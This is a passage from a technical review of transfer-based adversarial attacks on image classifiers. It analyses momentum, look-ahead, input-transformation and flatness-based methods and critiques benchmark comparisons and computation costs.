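Treating surrogates as training data is more doubtful, because an attacker often has only one. Typical bounds on the gap between training and test performance shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of independent training examples. With $n = 1$, such bounds guarantee almost nothing. Images made on one surrogate still transfer fairly often, so the networks must already have a lot in common. The analogy depends on this similarity but doesn't explain it.

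Lin and colleagues addressed the shortage of surrogate models through model augmentation, but the models they derive share all their weights, so they are far from independent.

Dong and colleagues' experiments with several real networks are a better test. They averaged the logits of three normally trained networks, attacked the average and tested the resulting images on a fourth network, the victim. The table compares this attack with one on the best single surrogate for each victim, giving success rates in percent, averaged over the four possible victims.

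| Attack | Best single surrogate | Three surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 27.0 | 57.8 |
| MI-FGSM | 59.4 | 78.8 |

Using three surrogates helps I-FGSM about as much as momentum does, and combining the two helps more than either alone. This fits the analogy, in which more data and a better optimiser both improve generalisation.

Comparing victim models to test data works best when the victims are ordinary convolutional networks. Test data normally come from the same source as the training data, but ensemble adversarially trained models and vision transformers differ systematically from the usual surrogates. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares transfer to domain generalisation, where the test data come from a different source, such as sketches when the training data are photographs.

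Even where the analogy holds, it doesn't explain how a particular technique helps. I-FGSM already fits its surrogate well, so momentum must help in some way other than improving the fit.

### Steadier directions

Dong and colleagues' main explanation is that momentum steadies the direction of the attack. They measured the cosine similarity of successive updates, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. If $d_t$ is the vector of signs at step $t$ and no gradient is exactly zero, then

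$$\cos(d_t, d_{t+1}) = \frac{d_t\cdot d_{t+1}}{\|d_t\|_2\,\|d_{t+1}\|_2} = 2q - 1$$

where $q$ is the share of pixel values that move the same way in both steps. If 80% of them do, the similarity is 0.6. Averaged over 1,000 images with Inception v3 as the surrogate, the similarity was higher for MI-FGSM than for I-FGSM.

"Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum" explains the effect of momentum on transfer in terms of "holes", small regions near an image where one network gives a wrong label and others don't. Liu and colleagues had found such regions when they plotted decision boundaries. I-FGSM follows each new gradient and can get trapped in a hole. Momentum keeps the attack's direction steadier, so it is more likely to pass through the hole and reach a region that several networks misclassify.

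The measurement doesn't test this account very well. MI-FGSM adds each gradient to a total that changes slowly, so its successive steps are bound to be similar whether or not this helps transfer. Dong and colleagues also didn't measure how often either attack ended in a hole. One way to check is to add a little noise to the finished images and see how often the surrogate returns to the right label, since noise should easily push an image out of a small hole.

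Steadiness also can't be the whole explanation. FGSM split into ten equal steps has a cosine similarity of exactly 1, but it transfers far less often than MI-FGSM. An attack has to change direction sometimes, because the gradient at the original image becomes outdated as the image moves.

### Larger perturbations within the same budget

Dong and colleagues also suggest that steadier steps help by making the total perturbation larger. An attack whose steps cancel each other out leaves part of its budget unused, and the L2 norm of the perturbation measures how much of the budget the attack has used.

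This explanation is closely tied to the one about direction. Suppose an attack takes $T$ sign steps of size $\alpha$ on an image with $N$ pixel values, and no value reaches 0 or 255. Squaring the total change and averaging over the pixel values gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\,\|x_T - x\|_2^2 = \alpha^2 \sum_{s=1}^{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\cos(d_s, d_t)$$

so the similarities between the steps completely determine the L2 norm. If every pair of different steps has the same similarity $c$, ten steps of 1.6 change each value by $16\sqrt{(1+9c)/10}$ levels (root mean square). That is 5.1 levels for $c = 0$, 11.9 for $c = 0.5$ and 16 for $c = 1$. Steadier steps can therefore triple the size of the perturbation without breaking the per-pixel limit.

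Some evidence suggests that larger perturbations transfer better. Lin and colleagues tested the Carlini and Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that fools the surrogate. It fooled Inception v3 on every image but Inception v4 on only 18.4%, compared with 26.7% for FGSM. This is the result we would expect if perturbation size affects transfer, though overfitting could also explain it.

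However, perturbation size can't explain why MI-FGSM beats FGSM, because FGSM already uses nearly the whole budget and MI-FGSM's perturbation can't have a noticeably larger L2 norm. Dong and colleagues' attacks with an L2 budget support the same conclusion. The one-step version uses the whole permitted length, and the momentum version can at most match it. With six other networks as surrogates and the ensemble adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 as the victim, the momentum attack succeeded on 56.4% of images, compared with 32.4% for the one-step attack and 19.9% for the iterative attack.

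A larger perturbation might still explain part of the gap between I-FGSM and MI-FGSM. One could measure how much by scaling up I-FGSM's perturbations to the same L2 norm as MI-FGSM's, within the per-pixel limit, and comparing success rates. Dong and colleagues did not make this comparison.

### Flatter regions of the loss

Later attacks rely on the idea that an adversarial image transfers better if the surrogate's loss is high both at the image and all around it. Suppose the surrogate's loss has two peaks along some direction. One is 2 levels wide and reaches a loss of 10, with a loss of 2 on either side. The other is 10 levels wide and reaches only 7. If the victim's loss has the same peaks shifted by 3 levels, an image at the centre of the surrogate's narrow peak has a loss of 2 on the victim, while an image at the centre of the broad one still has a loss of 7.

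Sharpness-aware minimisation applies a similar idea to training. It searches for weights at which the loss is low and stays low when they change slightly, because networks with such weights tend to generalise better.

Variance tuning pursues this by sampling random images around the current one. Wang and colleagues define its correction as

$$V(x) = \mathbb{E}_n\left[\nabla_x J(x+n,\, y)\right] - \nabla_x J(x,y)$$

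where $n$ is random noise of limited size and $\mathbb{E}_n$ is the average over it. (Despite the name, this is a difference between two gradients and not a statistical variance.) The momentum version, VMI-FGSM, adds $V$ to the current gradient, then normalises and accumulates the result as usual. If the attack computes $V$ at the current image, the current gradient cancels and only the average over the neighbours remains. According to Zhang and colleagues, the neighbours come from the previous iteration, so the cancellation is only approximate.

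Averaging the gradients over the neighbours gives the gradient of their average loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_n\left[\nabla_x J(x+n,y)\right] = \nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_n\left[J(x+n,y)\right]$$

The attack therefore climbs a smoothed version of the loss. In the example, the loss within 3 levels of the centre averages about 4.7 for the narrow peak and 7 for the broad one, so the smoothed loss is higher at the broad peak.

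Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP) considers the worst neighbour instead of the average one:

$$\max_{x^{adv}}\; \min_{\|n\|_\infty\le\epsilon_n} J(x^{adv}+n,\, y)$$

At each iteration, an inner attack searches for the small change $n$ that lowers the loss most, usually by making the surrogate more confident in the true class. The outer attack then computes its gradient at that worst point and raises the loss there. Within 3 levels, the narrow peak has a worst-case loss of 2 and the broad one has 7, so RAP favors the broad peak even more strongly. The inner search adds a lot of computation. With Zhang and colleagues' settings of 400 iterations, ten inner steps and no inner search during the first 100 iterations, RAP needs about 3,400 gradients per image, compared with ten for MI-FGSM.

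The gradient relevance attack (GRA) also averages gradients over random neighbours, but it adjusts the weight of the average at each step. If $g$ is the gradient at the current image, $\bar g$ the average over the neighbours and $s$ the cosine similarity of the two, it uses

$$s\,g + (1-s)\,\bar g$$

When the current gradient differs sharply from its neighbours, GRA gives it less weight as unreliable and relies mainly on the neighbours' average. At a similarity of 0.3, for example, the neighbours get 70% of the weight. GRA also reduces the step size at a pixel when the update there reverses direction, so it addresses both unsteady directions and local irregularities.

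All three attacks transfer better than MI-FGSM in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, but this doesn't prove that flatness is the reason. Averaging over noisy neighbours may also help by removing erratic parts of the gradient that are peculiar to the surrogate. Variance tuning can't separate these explanations, because the averaged gradient is also the gradient of the smoothed loss. RAP is a partial test, because it is designed to find flat regions without averaging over random noise.

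### Deceptive flatness

Zhang and colleagues argue that the flatness measures used in earlier attacks can be misleading. They distinguish two measures over a neighbourhood of radius ξ. Zeroth-order flatness, which RAP uses, is the largest drop in the loss between the adversarial image and any neighbour. First-order flatness is ξ times the largest gradient norm in the neighbourhood. The PGN ("penalize gradient norm") attack is designed to keep the second measure small.

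According to Zhang and colleagues, RAP can settle in a poor region if its radius or search steps are too small, while PGN can settle at a point with small gradients but steep slopes nearby. They call the second problem deceptive flatness and propose penalising both measures at once.

PGN's own definitions limit how often this problem can occur. Its proof uses the fact that the loss can't drop by more than the largest gradient norm times the distance. If the largest gradient norm in the neighbourhood is small, the neighbourhood can't contain a steep drop. PGN should therefore have this problem only if the steep slope lies outside its neighbourhood, or if it samples too few points to find the slope.

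Zhang and colleagues also offer a theoretical guarantee. With $L = -J$, so that a lower $L$ means a more successful attack, their bound has the form

$$\mathbb{E}\left[L_{victim}(x')\right] \le L_{surrogate}(x^{adv}) + \Psi(x^{adv}) + D$$

Here $x'$ is a random neighbour of the adversarial image, $\Psi$ combines the two flatness measures, and $D$ is the largest difference between the two models' losses near that image. The attacker can reduce $\Psi$ but has no access to $D$, which may be large.

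The left side also averages over neighbours, although the attacker submits only $x^{adv}$. For that image, an intermediate step of the proof gives $L_{victim}(x^{adv}) \le L_{surrogate}(x^{adv}) + D$, which has no flatness term. The bound is therefore compatible with flatness helping, but doesn't prove that it does.

Their attack, AFA, computes four gradients for each random neighbour. The gradient $g_0$ comes from the neighbour itself, $g_1$ from a point where the loss should be slightly lower, $g_2$ from a point where the gradient should be larger, and $g_3$ from a point slightly downhill from there. AFA then follows the sum

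$$g_0 + \lambda\left[\beta(g_1-g_0) + (1-\beta)(g_3-g_2)\right] + g_1 + g_2 + g_3$$

The part in square brackets represents the two flatness measures. Zhang and colleagues added the last three gradients because the attack performed worse without them. Their default settings are λ = 0.0032 and β = 0.5, and with these values the sum becomes

$$0.9984\,g_0 + 1.0016\,g_1 + 0.9984\,g_2 + 1.0016\,g_3$$

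The flatness terms change each weight by less than 0.2%. In practice, AFA simply averages gradients from four nearby points.

Zhang and colleagues also ran MI-FGSM with plain averaging over 20 random neighbours per step. The table gives success rates in percent for this and other attacks, using images made on Inception v3. The AFA column shows the attack without an extra component that spreads the sampled points more widely and raises success rates by up to 3 percentage points.

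| Victim | RAP | PGN | Plain averaging | AFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.5 | 85.6 | 79.9 | 87.2 |
| ResNet-101 | 76.7 | 81.6 | 75.5 | 87.2 |
| Inception v3, ens. adv. trained | 17.0 | 64.4 | 62.1 | 70.5 |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ens. adv. trained | 8.3 | 46.2 | 43.2 | 48.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 23.7 | 50.7 | 46.0 | 54.3 |
| PiT-S | 26.6 | 51.2 | 44.3 | 57.4 |

AFA beats plain averaging by 5 to 13 points, but it computes 80 gradients per step instead of 20. Zhang and colleagues did not test plain averaging with 80 gradients, so part of AFA's lead may come from the extra gradients. PGN, which penalises large gradients, beats plain averaging by only 2 to 7 points.

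The comparison with RAP, an attack designed to find flat regions, is more informative. RAP does slightly better than plain averaging on the two ordinary convolutional networks, but far worse on the adversarially trained models and the transformers. If flatness were all that mattered, RAP should do well on those too. The noise itself may also matter. AFA draws its neighbours from up to 48 levels away, and plain averaging presumably does the same, whereas RAP's inner search stays within 16 levels. The test is also imperfect because RAP runs longer and uses a different step size.

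Zhang and colleagues gave direct evidence of flatness by plotting the surrogate's loss around a few adversarial images along two random directions. AFA's images lay on broader plateaus than those of the other attacks. But two directions reveal little about a space with 268,203 dimensions, and the plots cover only the surrogate. They did not measure flatness over the whole dataset to check whether flatter images transfer more often.

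### Sign steps that do not converge

Tao and colleagues raise a different objection in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*. They point out that the attacks' names and motivation come from optimisation theory, but the attacks take sign steps, which can fail to reach the optimum even on convex problems.

For an attacker who maximises a loss, the equivalent is a concave problem such as

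$$J(x_1,x_2) = -|x_1-x_2| - \tfrac12|x_1+x_2|$$

The loss has its maximum, 0, at (0, 0). At (2.5, 1) the gradient is (−1.5, 0.5), so an I-FGSM step of size 1 leads to (1.5, 2). The gradient there is (0.5, −1.5), so the next step returns to (2.5, 1). Each step changes the two values by equal and opposite amounts, so their sum stays at 3.5. Smaller steps don't solve this, because the highest loss on the line where the sum is 3.5 is −1.75. An ordinary gradient step would reduce the sum, because it would lower one value by more than it raised the other.

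MI-FGSM with μ = 1 escapes this trap. Its normalised gradients at the first two points are (−0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, −0.75), which sum to (−0.5, −0.5), so the second step lowers both values. After three steps it reaches (−0.5, 0), where the loss is −0.75. Like any method with a fixed step size, though, it can't settle on the maximum.

In AdaMI, Tao and colleagues rescale MI-FGSM's accumulated gradient $g$ instead of taking its sign:

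$$v_{t+1} = \beta v_t + (1-\beta)\,g_{t+1}^2, \qquad x_{t+1} = P\left(x_t + \alpha_t\,\frac{g_{t+1}}{\sqrt{v_{t+1}+\delta}}\right)$$

Here $v$ is a running average of $g^2$ for each pixel value, δ is a tiny constant, as in Adam, and $P$ brings the image back within the perturbation budget and the valid pixel range. If β = 0, AdaMI takes sign steps again, so the problem in the example could return.

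Besides a concave loss and shrinking steps, in this case $\alpha_t = \alpha/\sqrt t$, the convergence proof requires bounded gradients and a decay factor that shrinks geometrically. The gap to the maximum after $T$ steps is then at most of the order

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_{t,i}^2}$$

where $g_{t,i}$ is the accumulated gradient for pixel value $i$ at step $t$. In the worst case this falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, the best possible order for concave losses whose gradients may jump. Ten steps reduce such a bound only to about a third of its value after one step. The result also applies to the average of all the images produced during the attack, whereas AdaMI returns the last one.

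### Convergence on the surrogate and success on victims

Tao and colleagues added their rescaling to seven momentum-based attacks, including MI-FGSM, NI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM, and generated adversarial images on a 34-layer ResNet. The rescaling raised each attack's success rate, averaged over seven victim models, by 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points. In the same experiment, VMI-FGSM beat MI-FGSM by about 10 points on average, so using gradients from neighbouring images helped far more than the rescaling and its convergence guarantee.

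AdaMI raised the surrogate's loss faster than MI-FGSM, but most of this improvement did not carry over to other networks. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that some gains are marginal and explain that transfer depends on more than how well the attack solves its optimisation problem. For example, they mention research linking better transfer to weaker interaction between the parts of a perturbation. Parts interact when their joint effect on the network differs from the sum of their separate effects.

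I-FGSM transfers poorly even though it fools the surrogate on almost every image. This doesn't settle whether better optimisation on the surrogate improves transfer, because an attack can fool the surrogate long before it converges to the maximum of the loss. Attacks that optimise better on the surrogate provide stronger evidence. Tao and colleagues tested APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size according to its progress, and AutoAttack, a combination of attacks used to test defences in white-box settings. The table gives success rates in percent.

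| Attack | ResNet-34 (surrogate) | Inception v3 | DenseNet-121 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 20.6 | 24.9 | 13.5 |
| APGD | 99.6 | 20.8 | 22.2 | 11.5 |
| AutoAttack | 99.6 | 20.7 | 21.5 | 10.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0 | 36.8 | 47.2 | 26.0 |

APGD and AutoAttack transfer no better than I-FGSM to Inception v3 and slightly worse to the other two victim models. More careful optimisation on the surrogate evidently doesn't improve transfer the way momentum does.

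The gap between surrogate and victim was even wider on Chinese traffic signs. I-FGSM fooled the ResNet-34 surrogate on every image, but it fooled a 101-layer ResNet on only 2.0%. MI-FGSM raised this to 8.2% and AdaMI to 9.5%. AdaMI's advantage over MI-FGSM was larger on VGG-16 (32.3% against 23.9%), so rescaling can sometimes help transfer more than it did on average on ImageNet.

Better optimisation is more obviously useful when the attacker has access to the model under attack. Tao and colleagues ran white-box attacks on PrismVLM, a model that answers questions about images. When the questions came with text extracted from the image, the model's accuracy was 61.9% without an attack, 31.6% under the momentum attack and 24.5% under AdaMI.

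## How large the gains are in combination and under equal conditions

Momentum, the look-ahead and scale copies change different parts of an attack, so an attacker can combine them with each other and with other techniques. *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* combined all three with random resizing and padding, a smoothed gradient and several surrogates, and reached success rates above 90% on defended models. In later benchmarks that tested the techniques separately under common settings, the gains varied greatly with the victim model and the amount of computation.

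### Resizing, smoothing and several surrogates

The diverse input method (DIM), which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2019, transforms the image before the attack computes a gradient. With a set probability, usually 0.5, it resizes the image by a random amount and pads it to a fixed size, which slightly changes the object's size and position. DIM draws a new transformation at every step, so the accumulated gradient covers up to ten versions of the image, although each step computes only one gradient.

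The translation-invariant method (TIM), also from 2019, aims to average gradients over shifted copies of the image. Let $T_s$ shift an image by $s$ pixels, and let $w_s$ be the weight of that shift. By the chain rule, the gradient of the average loss is

$$\nabla_x \sum_s w_s\, J(T_s x,\, y) = \sum_s w_s\, T_{-s}\big[(\nabla J)(T_s x,\, y)\big]$$

Computing this exactly takes one gradient per shift. TIM saves the work by assuming that the gradient at the shifted image is the same array of numbers as the gradient at the original. The sum then becomes a weighted average of shifted versions of a single gradient, which is a convolution with a kernel $W$ that contains the weights:

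$$\sum_s w_s\, T_{-s}\big[\nabla J(x,y)\big] = W * \nabla J(x,y)$$

Lin and colleagues used a 7 by 7 Gaussian kernel, which replaces each gradient value with a weighted average of 49 neighbouring values. The attack still needs only one gradient per step.

The assumption doesn't follow from translation invariance. If the loss were exactly the same after shifting the image, the gradient would shift along with the image. Each term of the exact sum would shift it back, so the average would be the original gradient, unsmoothed. By the same argument, perfect scale invariance would make SIM useless. TIM is therefore best understood as smoothing the gradient, which makes neighbouring pixels more likely to change in the same direction.

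An attacker with several surrogates also has to combine their outputs. According to Wang and colleagues, Liu and colleagues averaged the networks' probabilities, and Dong and colleagues proposed averaging their logits or their losses instead. Logit averaging computes

$$z(x) = \sum_k w_k\, z_k(x)$$

where $z_k$ are the logits of network $k$ and the weights $w_k$ add up to 1. The attack then applies softmax and the cross-entropy loss to $z$ as if it came from a single network.

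Whether the attack averages losses, probabilities or logits matters when it has fooled some surrogates but not others. Suppose there are two classes and two equally weighted surrogates. Network A still gives the true class a logit 8 higher than the wrong class, while network B already gives the wrong class a logit 2 higher. If the attack averages the losses, the average is about 2,600 times as sensitive to a change in B's logits as to one in A's, because A's loss is almost flat when A is so confident. The attack would therefore keep working mainly on B, which it has already fooled. Averaging probabilities reduces the ratio to about 300. Averaging logits makes the loss equally sensitive to both networks, because it depends only on the true class's average lead, which is 3.

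### The full combination in 2020

SI-NI-TI-DIM, the full combination, adds two operations to each step of SI-NI-FGSM. It randomly resizes and pads each of the five scaled copies, as in DIM, before computing their gradients, and it smooths the averaged gradient with TIM's kernel before normalising it.

The table gives average success rates in percent, calculated from Lin and colleagues' results. The normally trained victims are Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and the 101-layer ResNet v2. The four surrogates are these three networks and Inception v3. The adversarially trained victims are the three ensemble adversarially trained models.

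| Attack | Inception v3 to normally trained victims | Inception v3 to adv. trained victims | Four surrogates to adv. trained victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIM | 43.4 | 19.4 | 63.9 |
| DIM | 61.5 | 16.2 | 56.3 |
| TI-DIM | 61.7 | 32.0 | 79.6 |
| SI-NI-FGSM | 72.3 | 26.3 | – |
| SI-NI-TIM | 73.2 | 43.7 | 89.3 |
| SI-NI-DIM | 80.6 | 30.6 | 81.0 |
| SI-NI-TI-DIM | 80.7 | 53.0 | 93.5 |

DIM and TIM help most against different victims. Adding DIM to SI-NI-FGSM gains 8 points on normally trained victims and 4 on adversarially trained ones. Adding TIM gains 1 point on normally trained victims and 17 on adversarially trained ones. With its best single surrogate, Inception-ResNet v2, the full attack reached 68.5% on the adversarially trained victims, and using all four networks as surrogates added another 25 points.

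The average of 93.5% was striking at the time because none of the four surrogate networks had any defence. Lin and colleagues concluded that ensemble adversarial training offers little guarantee of robustness against transfer attacks.

They also attacked six other defences with images made on the same four networks. The first three were the top three defences in the 2017 competition: a denoising network (HGD), random resizing and padding, and the third-placed entry. Two others, feature distillation and ComDefend, compress the image to remove the perturbation. The last was randomised smoothing, a method that provides certified robustness. The success rates in percent were:

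| Defence | MI-FGSM | TI-DIM | SI-NI-TI-DIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HGD | 36.9 | 84.8 | 96.1 |
| Random resizing and padding | 29.3 | 75.3 | 91.3 |
| Third place, 2017 | 40.8 | 80.7 | 94.4 |
| Feature distillation | 51.6 | 83.5 | 95.4 |
| ComDefend | 47.5 | 79.1 | 93.3 |
| Randomised smoothing | 27.1 | 50.3 | 71.4 |
| *Average* | *38.9* | *75.6* | *90.3* |

Of the improvement over MI-FGSM, 37 points came from DIM and TIM and 15 from the look-ahead and scale copies. These figures depend on the order in which the techniques were added, since a technique added last has less room for improvement. The random resizing defence uses the same kind of transformation as DIM, so a DIM attack is in effect already optimised against it.

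These comparisons don't separate the look-ahead from the scale copies, because Lin and colleagues always added both. They also don't equalise computation, since the scale copies make the full attack use five times as much as TI-DIM. With four surrogates, it computes 20 network gradients per step, or 200 over the usual ten steps. The paper's settings are inconsistent and also list 16 steps, which would require 320 gradients.

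### The optimisers in the 2026 benchmark

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues runs every untargeted attack for ten steps on the usual images with the usual budget. Most attacks, including all those in the next table, use a ResNet-50 surrogate. Wang and colleagues report an average over thirteen models, including ResNet-50 itself. Since nearly every iterative attack fools the surrogate, including it raises MI-FGSM's average from 33.1% to 38.3%.

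The table shows the published average, in percent, and separate averages, excluding the surrogate, for the three types of victim. It includes enhanced momentum, which samples gradients along a line, as well as variance tuning and gradient relevance (GRA), which use gradients from random neighbours.

| Attack | All 13 models | 3 convolutional victims | 4 transformers | 5 defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
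| I-FGSM | 27.7 | 29.3 | 12.3 | 24.6 |
| FGSM | 30.3 | 45.2 | 16.0 | 28.9 |
| MI-FGSM | 38.3 | 49.6 | 22.8 | 31.5 |
| NI-FGSM | 40.0 | 54.9 | 24.7 | 31.4 |
| Variance tuning (VMI-FGSM) | 52.7 | 65.0 | 46.7 | 40.8 |
| Enhanced momentum (EMI-FGSM) | 54.7 | 76.9 | 44.4 | 40.6 |
| GRA | 67.9 | 83.3 | 63.0 | 56.6 |

Momentum adds about 20 points to I-FGSM on each convolutional victim and 7 to 12 on each transformer. Nesterov's look-ahead adds less, and its gain depends more on the victim. NI-FGSM beats MI-FGSM by 8.6 points on VGG-16 and 5.9 on MobileNet v2, but by only 1.5 on Inception v3 and 0.9 on the original vision transformer, ViT. On the defences, NI-FGSM ranges from 0.3 points better than MI-FGSM to 0.8 worse. Its overall lead of 1.7 points therefore comes mainly from VGG-16 and MobileNet v2.

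The ranking also depends on the type of victim model. Enhanced momentum beats variance tuning by 12 points on the convolutional victims but trails it on the transformers, so an overall average depends on how many models of each type the benchmark includes.

Two attacks similar to MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM do somewhat better than both. IE-FGSM averages the gradient at the current image with the gradient at a look-ahead point along it, and scores 43.1% over all thirteen models using two gradients per step. GI-FGSM first takes several large steps to initialise the accumulated gradient, and scores 44.7%. Both gains are small compared with those from sampling many neighbours.

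### Errors that no attack caused

One of the five defences is a model by Wong, Rice and Kolter, who developed a form of adversarial training that needs less compute. Against this model, the nominal success rates are 39.7% for I-FGSM, 40.6% for MI-FGSM and 40.8% for NI-FGSM. These rates differ by only about one percentage point, whereas I-FGSM has a far lower rate than MI-FGSM on all the ordinary networks.

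This is probably because the model misclassifies many images even without an attack. The success rate counts every wrong label, including those the model would give the clean image. Wang and colleagues' tables have no row for clean images, but the lowest rate of any untargeted attack on this model is 38.4%. The clean error is probably close to that figure, since an attack would rarely correct many of the model's mistakes.

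If the clean error is $c$ and images that were wrong before the attack stay wrong, an attack with a measured rate $a$ fools a share of

$$\frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

of the images that the model originally classified correctly. With $c$ at 38.4%, this share is about 2% for I-FGSM and 4% for both MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM. Even GRA, with a measured rate of 49.7%, would fool only about 18%. The model therefore resists these attacks much better than the table suggests.

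Randomised smoothing shows a similar pattern, with attack success rates of 26.2% for I-FGSM, 27.4% for MI-FGSM and 27.6% for NI-FGSM. Publishing each model's error on clean images would make such results much easier to interpret.

### Input transformations and ensembles

Wang and colleagues built their input transformation attacks on MI-FGSM, so comparing the rows with MI-FGSM's shows what each transformation adds. The success rates in percent, again with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, were:

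| Attack | All 13 models | 3 convolutional victims | 4 transformers | 5 defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 38.3 | 49.6 | 22.8 | 31.5 |
| TIM | 38.8 | 47.9 | 18.5 | 37.7 |
| SIM | 47.9 | 62.2 | 38.3 | 36.5 |
| DIM | 49.6 | 64.8 | 40.5 | 38.1 |
| Admix | 56.6 | 75.1 | 50.6 | 41.7 |

SIM raises the success rate on all twelve victims, and by more on transformers than on convolutional networks. On Visformer, for example, it adds 22 points, compared with 4 for the look-ahead. But it adds only 0.2 points on the adversarially trained model and 0.9 on randomised smoothing. Most of its gain on the defences comes from HGD, where the success rate rises from 17.9% to 35.6%.

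DIM beats SIM on eleven of the twelve victim models, although DIM normally computes one gradient per step and SIM computes five. In Lin and colleagues' tests, SIM's advantage was clearest on the ensemble adversarially trained models, which this benchmark leaves out.

TIM scores 4 points lower than MI-FGSM on transformers but 6 points higher on defences, which its average doesn't show. The largest gain is on DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model to remove perturbations before classification. Against it, TIM succeeds on 32.3% of images, compared with 13.3% for MI-FGSM and 15.8% for FGSM. TIM's smooth perturbations are probably harder to remove than fine-grained noise.

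Using several real networks still helps considerably. The benchmark's basic ensemble attack uses ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet v2 and Inception v3 as surrogates. On the nine models that are not surrogates, it averages 52.2%, compared with 27.7% for MI-FGSM from ResNet-50 alone and 37.3% for SIM. Four networks and five scale copies require a similar number of gradients, so different weights and architectures seem to add more useful variety than different pixel scales.

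With only one surrogate, GRA leads this ensemble by 7 points on the nine victims they share. Comparing their published averages, 67.9% for GRA and 66.8% for the ensemble, is misleading because the ensemble's average includes four surrogates, each with a success rate above 99%.

The benchmark doesn't test combinations across categories, so it has no equivalent of SI-NI-TI-DIM. Its strongest input transformation attack, OPS, combines transformations with random perturbations and reaches an average of 91.2% from ResNet-50 alone.

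### Counting gradients

The attacks in these tables use very different amounts of computation. The next table estimates the number of gradients per image at ten steps and gives the average success rate over the twelve victims, excluding the surrogate. The gradient estimates are based on assumed settings. For enhanced momentum, SIM and Admix, these come from the original papers. For variance tuning and GRA, they are 20 neighbours, a common choice, plus the current image. Wang and colleagues give such settings only in their published code.

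| Attack | Gradients per image | Average over 12 victims (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 28.7 |
| I-FGSM | 10 | 21.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 10 | 33.1 |
| TIM | 10 | 33.9 |
| NI-FGSM | 10 | 35.0 |
| DIM | 10 | 45.6 |
| SIM | 50 | 43.5 |
| EMI-FGSM | 110 | 50.9 |
| Admix | 150 | 53.0 |
| VMI-FGSM | 210 | 48.8 |
| GRA | 210 | 65.4 |

Momentum adds 11 points to I-FGSM, and DIM adds another 12, both without extra gradients. Extra computation doesn't explain all of the gains, because GRA does much better than variance tuning with roughly the same number of gradients. But the table can't show whether SIM's transformation is better than another way of using 50 gradients.

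Giving MI-FGSM more steps wouldn't make the comparison fair. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, ran momentum and look-ahead attacks from Inception v3 for up to 100 steps. All of them converged within ten steps, after which their transfer stayed level or fell. NI-FGSM's look-ahead helped only in the early steps.

They also varied how many past gradients the look-ahead uses. It worked best with only the latest one, as in Wang, Lin and colleagues' pre-gradient attack, and became less effective as they added more. This supports the view that old gradients are a poor guide for the look-ahead, although adding gradients may also have lengthened the look-ahead step.

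An equal-compute comparison would fix the number of gradients per image and let each attack divide them between steps and copies. Researchers would have to tune that division on victim models other than those in the final test. They would also need a simple control, such as MI-FGSM with gradients averaged over noisy or randomly resized copies, to show how much averaging of any kind achieves. Results at several levels of computation would show whether an attack is better in general or only with many gradients. If the surrogates differed in size, running time would be a better measure of computation than the number of gradients.

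Zhao and colleagues carried out part of such a test by comparing DIM, TIM, SIM, variance tuning and Admix with the same number of random copies per step. They used 5,000 images, an Inception v3 surrogate and three convolutional victims. DIM was best in every case and TIM was often second, whether the attacks used one, five or twenty copies. All five attacks improved as the number of copies grew. Zhao and colleagues concluded that changing an image's geometry works better than changing its pixel values, adding noise or mixing in other images.

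TIM's good result there looks inconsistent with its poor result on convolutional victim models in the 2026 benchmark. This may be because an attack with several random copies has to shift the image itself, whereas standard TIM smooths a single gradient, which the derivation above shows is a different operation.

### Baselines that make a new attack look better

Wang and colleagues argue that unfair comparisons are common in this field. Several gradient-based attacks published after variance tuning perform worse than it does, including AI-FGTM, which averages 36.3%, and AdaMSI-FGM, which averages 39.9%. Wang and colleagues see the same problem among input transformations. DEM, a 2020 extension of DIM that averages over several resized copies, scores 68.1%, and some later attacks that also use several copies score lower. Other papers compare new input transformations only with gradient-based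 attacks, which are often weaker.

Comparing AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM with variance tuning has the same problem of unequal computation, because these two attacks compute only one gradient per step. However, AI-FGTM, the hyperbolic tangent attack from *Making Adversarial Examples More Transferable and Indistinguishable*, scores 2 points below MI-FGSM with the same amount of computation.

It also fits badly with the benchmark's conclusion that faster-converging optimisers transfer better. Wang and colleagues cite NI-FGSM, enhanced momentum and AI-FGTM as support, but in their table AI-FGTM trails MI-FGSM, and enhanced momentum has the advantage of using many more gradients.

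They recommend that researchers compare attacks within the same category, report how much computation each attack uses, and save adversarial images in a standard format before testing them. Saving rounds pixel values to whole numbers, and some formats also compress the image, which may weaken attacks that depend on very fine differences.

Attacks with the same budget can still differ in how noticeably they alter images. Zhao and colleagues evaluated 23 attacks with a maximum change of 16 and found that the perturbations varied widely in visibility. All the transfer attacks altered images more noticeably than plain PGD.

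### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still use these techniques both as baselines and as components. In *Leveraging Spatial Invariance to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2025), Zhou, Li and colleagues proposed an attack called SID. It shrinks the image, moves it to random positions and blends small versions of it into parts of the picture. At each step it averages gradients over 20 such copies. They tested SID and three other recent attacks that also use 20 copies (SSA, SIA and BSR), first with plain momentum and then with the Nesterov look-ahead in its place. The table gives average success rates in percent over eight victims, with Inception v3 as the surrogate.

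| Attack | With momentum | With look-ahead | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA | 65.6 | 56.3 | −9.3 |
| SIA | 72.1 | 66.5 | −5.6 |
| BSR | 69.1 | 66.7 | −2.4 |
| SID | 80.1 | 73.8 | −6.3 |

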